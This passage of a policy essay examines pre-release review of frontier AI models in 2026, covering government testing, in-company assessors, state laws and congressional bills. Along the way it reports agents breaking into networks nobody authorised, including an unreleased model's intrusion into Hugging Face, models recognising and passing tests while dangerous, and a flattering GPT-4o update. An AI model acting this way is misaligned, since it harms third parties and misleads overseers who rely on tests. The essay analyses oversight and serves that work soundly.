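The ranking also depends on what a model can do. If it only answers customers' questions about delivery fees, it has few ways to act, and learning from its failures works nearly as well as it does for a payroll program. If the same model runs as an agent with access to other companies' networks, its developer may not see a small failure to learn from before a serious one.

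## What review before release adds, and what it costs

If a serious failure could happen before any minor one, a developer could ask outsiders to look for it before release, or a government could require such a review. By December 2026 a good deal of this review was happening, but most of it depended on the developer's consent, and few reviewers could stop a release.

### Who examines models now

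The main American scheme comes from the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the White House had postponed a signing in May because it feared the order would hurt American competitiveness. The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

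*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order as printed in the Federal Register, sets up classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer who takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The government helps choose these organisations, which get the model early partly so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

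These tests measure what a model could do to a network. The order does not mention testing whether a model would attack a network that nobody had told it to touch, which is the question that matters for misalignment.

Officials finished the detailed framework by August 1 and showed it to selected technology companies. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right then asked the White House to publish it, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

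The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models under agreements with their developers. It sometimes works with Britain's AISI, as it did on Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights.

In September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They have since agreed that each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

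Some outsiders already work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, much the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

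State laws mostly require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with 72 hours to report. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year. None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

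The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but not to get approval before release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model for testing, require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine developers that refuse. This power would work well on a hosted model but badly on weights that people have already downloaded.

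### Which bills could stop a release

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before the US Congress in early December 2026, none of which had become law. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test | What could stop a release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
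| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | An order from the commerce secretary | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Lack of approval | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | A government order | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan |

The bills differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under MONITOR, a developer without approval has to wait, whereas a power to block lets the developer go ahead unless an official acts in time. FRONTIER also has no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have less to measure a model against. SAFE has such standards and would hold developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders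 almost at once.

Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That description is hard to reconcile with the June order, which states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement. It fits better with what happened to Anthropic that month, when export controls led the company to shut down two models. An official who wants to stop a release can sometimes use a law written for another purpose, but the developer then has no agreed standard to meet and no clear way to appeal.

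In separate talks, senators also discussed letting the federal government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the negotiators wanted developers to be able to challenge a block in federal court. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws, and its text had not been published as of September.

Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. This was a considerable retreat from the standing power to block models that the company had proposed in June. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. A requirement to prove an imminent catastrophe could work against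 a model that has already attacked someone, but it would be nearly useless against one that testers could not show to be safe.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a weaker proposal, under which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. The Institute concludes that this requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The requirement would also give developers a reason to want CAISI to work slowly.

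### How a veto makes firms produce evidence

The best reason to have a power to refuse approval is its effect on what developers do beforehand. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe approval regulation as combining the power to require tests with the power to refuse approval based on the results. Governments can have either power without the other. For example, a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required AI developers to report certain test results but gave no one the power to refuse approval based on them.

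Regulators usually want more confidence in a product than the firm would need before launching it. A firm that faces a veto therefore has a reason to test more, and to test in the way the regulator wants.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its new agent is safe, and would be content to release it. The regulator insists on 99 per cent. Assume that a safe agent passes every test, while a dangerous one passes each test half the time, independently of the others. After the agent has passed k tests in a row, the chance that it is safe is

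0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5ᵏ)

Without the regulator's requirement, the developer would run no further tests. To meet it, the developer has to run four, because passing three raises the figure only to 98.6 per cent, while passing four raises it to 99.3 per cent.

Suppose that a dangerous agent often recognises the tests and passes 95 per cent of them. The developer then needs 47 passes in a row. If a dangerous agent would pass every time, no number of passes will raise the figure above 90 per cent, and the developer has to find another kind of evidence, such as records of what the agent did when it had no reason to suspect a test. A veto can therefore push developers to improve their methods as well as repeat them. But this only works if the regulator can tell a good test from a useless one, because a regulator who counted 47 worthless passes as proof would approve the dangerous agent with more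 confidence.

Carpenter and Ezell describe another incentive. Drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company needs to stay on good terms with the regulator who will judge its next drug. Frontier developers replace their models much faster than drug companies do their drugs, so a developer caught hiding a bad result would face the same regulator again within months.

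The FDA's system depends on conditions that do not hold in every industry. Carpenter and Ezell list several, some of which law and regulation helped to create. Frontier AI meets some of the listed conditions much better than others.

- The regulator can identify the product. A drug is a particular molecule. A model's behaviour depends on its instructions and tools as well as its weights, and customers can fine-tune it.
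- The regulator can identify the firms. This condition holds well for now, since the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs.
- Tests can measure the risk. Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver, and they have established ways of measuring the damage. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways in which an agent might go wrong.
- Outsiders can see that a test took place. Hospitals, funders and statisticians all take part in drug trials. A developer can test a model privately and say nothing about a bad result, unless assessors work inside the company or the law makes it register its tests in advance.
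- Outsiders can see that a product exists. It is hard to sell a new drug in secret, because insurers pay only for drugs on their lists. A developer can use a new model inside the company for months without telling anyone.

These gaps are a good argument against copying the FDA's procedure but a weaker one against a veto, because Congress could close some of them by law. For example, it could require developers to register each large training run and each safety test. Passing a law would not produce a reliable test for misalignment, however.

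### What each form of review could catch

Learning from use fails when nobody notices a failure, nobody can undo it, or the repair does not hold. Different forms of review help with different problems.

| Form of review | A hidden failure | A harm nobody can undo | A repair that does not hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day government test | Finds what shows up under test | Gives defenders a head start | Helps only if the testers come back |
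| Assessors inside the company | Best chance of finding it | They can warn but not stop | They can ask what the repair changed |
| Yearly audit | Finds missing safeguards | Little help | Checks old repairs, perhaps months late |
| Incident reports | Only once someone has noticed | Too late for the first one | Show that a fault has returned |
| Power to block | None by itself | Can stop it in advance | Can demand evidence before the next release |

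Assessors inside the company have the best chance of finding a hidden failure because they can read records that outsiders never see. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. More tests of a finished model would have added little to those signs, but someone with no stake in the schedule might have taken them more seriously.

The flattering GPT-4o update is a similar case, since OpenAI released it despite some expert testers' doubts. An outside reviewer with different priorities could have reached another decision from the same tests. Independence therefore has some value even while the science of testing is poor. Payment can weaken it, because an auditor whom the developer hires and can replace has more reason to please the developer than a government examiner does.

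The power to block a release matters most before a developer publishes a model's weights, because no one can recall them afterwards. The case is less clear for a hosted model. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days, so a regulator who had delayed it for a month would have prevented only a few days of harm. But an agent with access to other companies' networks can do irreversible damage even if its developer could withdraw it within an hour.

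No form of review in the table is very good at judging whether a fault has been fixed. A developer who has only suppressed a fault may honestly report that it is gone. Researchers have found such hidden faults because they knew what was in the bad training data. A reviewer needs the same information, which a 30-day test of the finished model does not necessarily provide.

### Delay, favouritism and secrecy

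Review takes time, and frontier models do not stay at the frontier for long. If a model is current for 10 to 15 months, a 30-day wait uses up 7 to 10 per cent of that time, and the 90 days in the first version of the order would have used up 20 to 30 per cent. Review also delays access for users, including defenders who would have used the model to find holes in their own systems. The June order reduces the harm to defenders by giving trusted partners early access.

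Review may delay release by less than the full review period, because reviewers can work while the developer is still running its own tests. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main burden of approval regulation comes from the experiments before the decision, not the decision itself. Review therefore burdens mainly developers that would otherwise have skipped those experiments, and the purpose of the veto is to get them run.

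Large firms can pay for lawyers and withstand long delays more easily than small ones, so the usual answer is to exempt small developers. Rep. Obernolte's office defended the first FRONTIER Act by saying it covered only companies with substantial spending on AI research and development. In the July version, the heavier duties applied to developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and companies that size can pay for an audit.

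A spending threshold is clear and public, but it would miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train. A threshold based on ability, like the NSA's, would catch such a model, but a small developer would have trouble knowing in advance whether its model was covered, especially if the tests were classified. Lawmakers can reduce one of these problems only by accepting more of the other, or by using both thresholds and reviewing more models.

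Keeping test questions secret is easier to justify than keeping rules secret. Developers who know the questions can train a model to pass them, and a published test of hacking ability might teach people how to hack. Neither reason applies to the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) complains that no public version of these criteria exists. It also objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch its mistakes.

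The Federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while officials keep the final decision. These centres already have secure premises and expert staff, and they do not depend on developers for money. Another stage would take more time, but this is a sensible way to keep the questions secret without asking companies to trust a single agency. Smaller developers would benefit most, since the White House generally left them out when it previewed the framework.

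Governments may also lack the people to do this well. If five developers each submitted four models a year and each review took 30 days, there would be 600 days of review a year, so on average fewer than two reviews would be under way at once. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors from scratch. The number of reviews looks manageable, but it would be harder to recruit and keep people who understand frontier models as well as the developers' own staff do.

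### Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience

A different objection is that review of the leading models achieves little if anyone can download a similar open-weight model a few months later. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this argument in May 2026 in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's unpredictable risks justified "extraordinary" rules to keep companies from selling dangerous products.

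Kapoor and Narayanan give three signs that an intervention is extraordinary. It restricts people because of harms that have not happened yet. It burdens those not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses. It avoids the normal process of government by relying on emergency powers or executive orders. An intervention needs stronger justification the more of these signs it shows.

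They compare restrictions on AI with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. That effort could work only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the basic techniques are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. They expect that a government trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would need ever stricter measures, ending with controls on open-weight models and on research. They ask anyone who favours such measures where they would stop.

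Some critics of review before release would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments and companies would use AI tools to test the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids, pay people who find security flaws, and screen orders for synthetic biological material. These measures help no matter where an attack comes from.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is software that finds vulnerabilities automatically. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs until something breaks, and symbolic execution tools work out which inputs would reach a particular piece of code. These tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers could use them, but so did defenders, who had better access to their own systems, and software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models,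 which add to these tools, should need extraordinary treatment when the tools did not.

The example is a good one, and they accept that the earlier changes did harm when teenagers brought down leading websites, and that government action might have reduced the damage. But the rush in autumn 2026 to patch flaws that AI tools had found makes the comparison less reassuring. A fuzzer also stops once it has found a crash, while an agent can go on to write the attack, choose a target and carry it out.

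Kapoor and Narayanan do not oppose all review. They rank voluntary evaluation before deployment, then the subject of a rumoured executive order, relatively low on their scale of extraordinary measures. Done well, it could give defenders more time to prepare. Review and resilience therefore support each other. If an open-weight model will match the leading models' hacking ability in six months, a hospital would want to know now, and testing the leading models is one of the few ways to find out.

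Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is mostly about people who misuse AI, and their three signs give a different result for misalignment. When an agent breaks into a company that its user never mentioned, there is no criminal to blame, and the developer who trained the agent is much closer to being responsible. After July 2026, the harm is no longer entirely hypothetical, though it has been small so far. And if Congress passed a review law after public debate, that would be the normal process of government. By their standards, a statutory check for misalignment is less extraordinary than a ban on publishing hacking tools. The check also would not need to prevent similar models from ever spreading, because most people who run a misaligned agent would prefer one that works properly.

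It is still fair to object that American restrictions would stop at the border. American law could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3 in China. A government that blocked a similar American model would protect the public from that model but leave copies of Kimi K3 in circulation.

Weak government is at least as much a problem for resilience as for review. Its proponents admit that resilience requires action from many more people than restrictions on a few companies do, and that the US federal government is not known for coordinating such work. A reviewer has to understand the models of about five developers, whereas resilience has to reach every small hospital with an old computer system. A government too weak to review five developers is therefore unlikely to protect thousands of hospitals, though this is no reason to give up on resilience.

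### Risks that begin before release

Other critics think that review at release comes too late. In 2023 Korzekwa, writing for the research group AI Impacts, described many AI policy proposals as sharing a "product safety model", in which a developer builds the system, someone evaluates it, and it either goes into use or goes back for more work. That makes sense for cars, since a faulty brake line threatens hardly anyone until the car is on the road. As an example from AI, Korzekwa cited a US Defense Department diagram in which the first formal evaluation came after the system had been acquired or developed.

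Korzekwa argued that a capable AI system could do harm while its developer was still training or testing it. It might find a weakness in the computers around it or persuade an employee to help, and it would have a reason to avoid being noticed. Review before release prevents harm by giving a system influence only after it has passed, which does not work if the system can gain influence without being given it.

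In 2023, the idea that an unreleased model could cause harm was largely speculation. In July 2026, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion into Hugging Face. A review of products before release would not have examined that model.

The reviewers can cause the same problem. Agents attacked outsiders during AISI's July test, a government evaluation that had no live monitoring of its own. A law that required more testing by more organisations would create more opportunities for such accidents, so it would also need rules on isolating the models and monitoring them during tests.

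Some current proposals cover earlier stages. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate to require independent evaluation before a developer deploys a model "both internally and externally". The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal deployment. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research. The July version of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counted catastrophic risks from developing or storing a model as well as from deploying it. California law already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

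A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can do the research that produces their successors. Rep. Whitesides' office says the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Approval regulation can begin before release. A drug company needs the FDA's permission to test a new drug on people, long before it asks to sell the drug. Carpenter and Ezell describe the regulator's veto as covering stages of development as well as the final product. The equivalent for AI would be a check before a developer gives a new model something dangerous, such as open internet access or the freedom to work for days without supervision.

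Such checks would be more intrusive than review at release. Developers produce many intermediate versions of a model and use some of them every day, so requiring approval for each would nearly halt their work. A rule tied to access would affect fewer versions, but someone would have to verify that the developer was obeying it. Reviewers inside the company could do this better than an agency that waits for an application. But they would also learn valuable secrets, so thieves or foreign governments could target them as well as the company's staff.

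Korzekwa was reluctant to propose an alternative and thought product-safety rules might still be useful alongside other rules, especially early on. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI are now the closest thing to a check on models before release, but they are there at the companies' invitation and have no power to stop a training run or a test.
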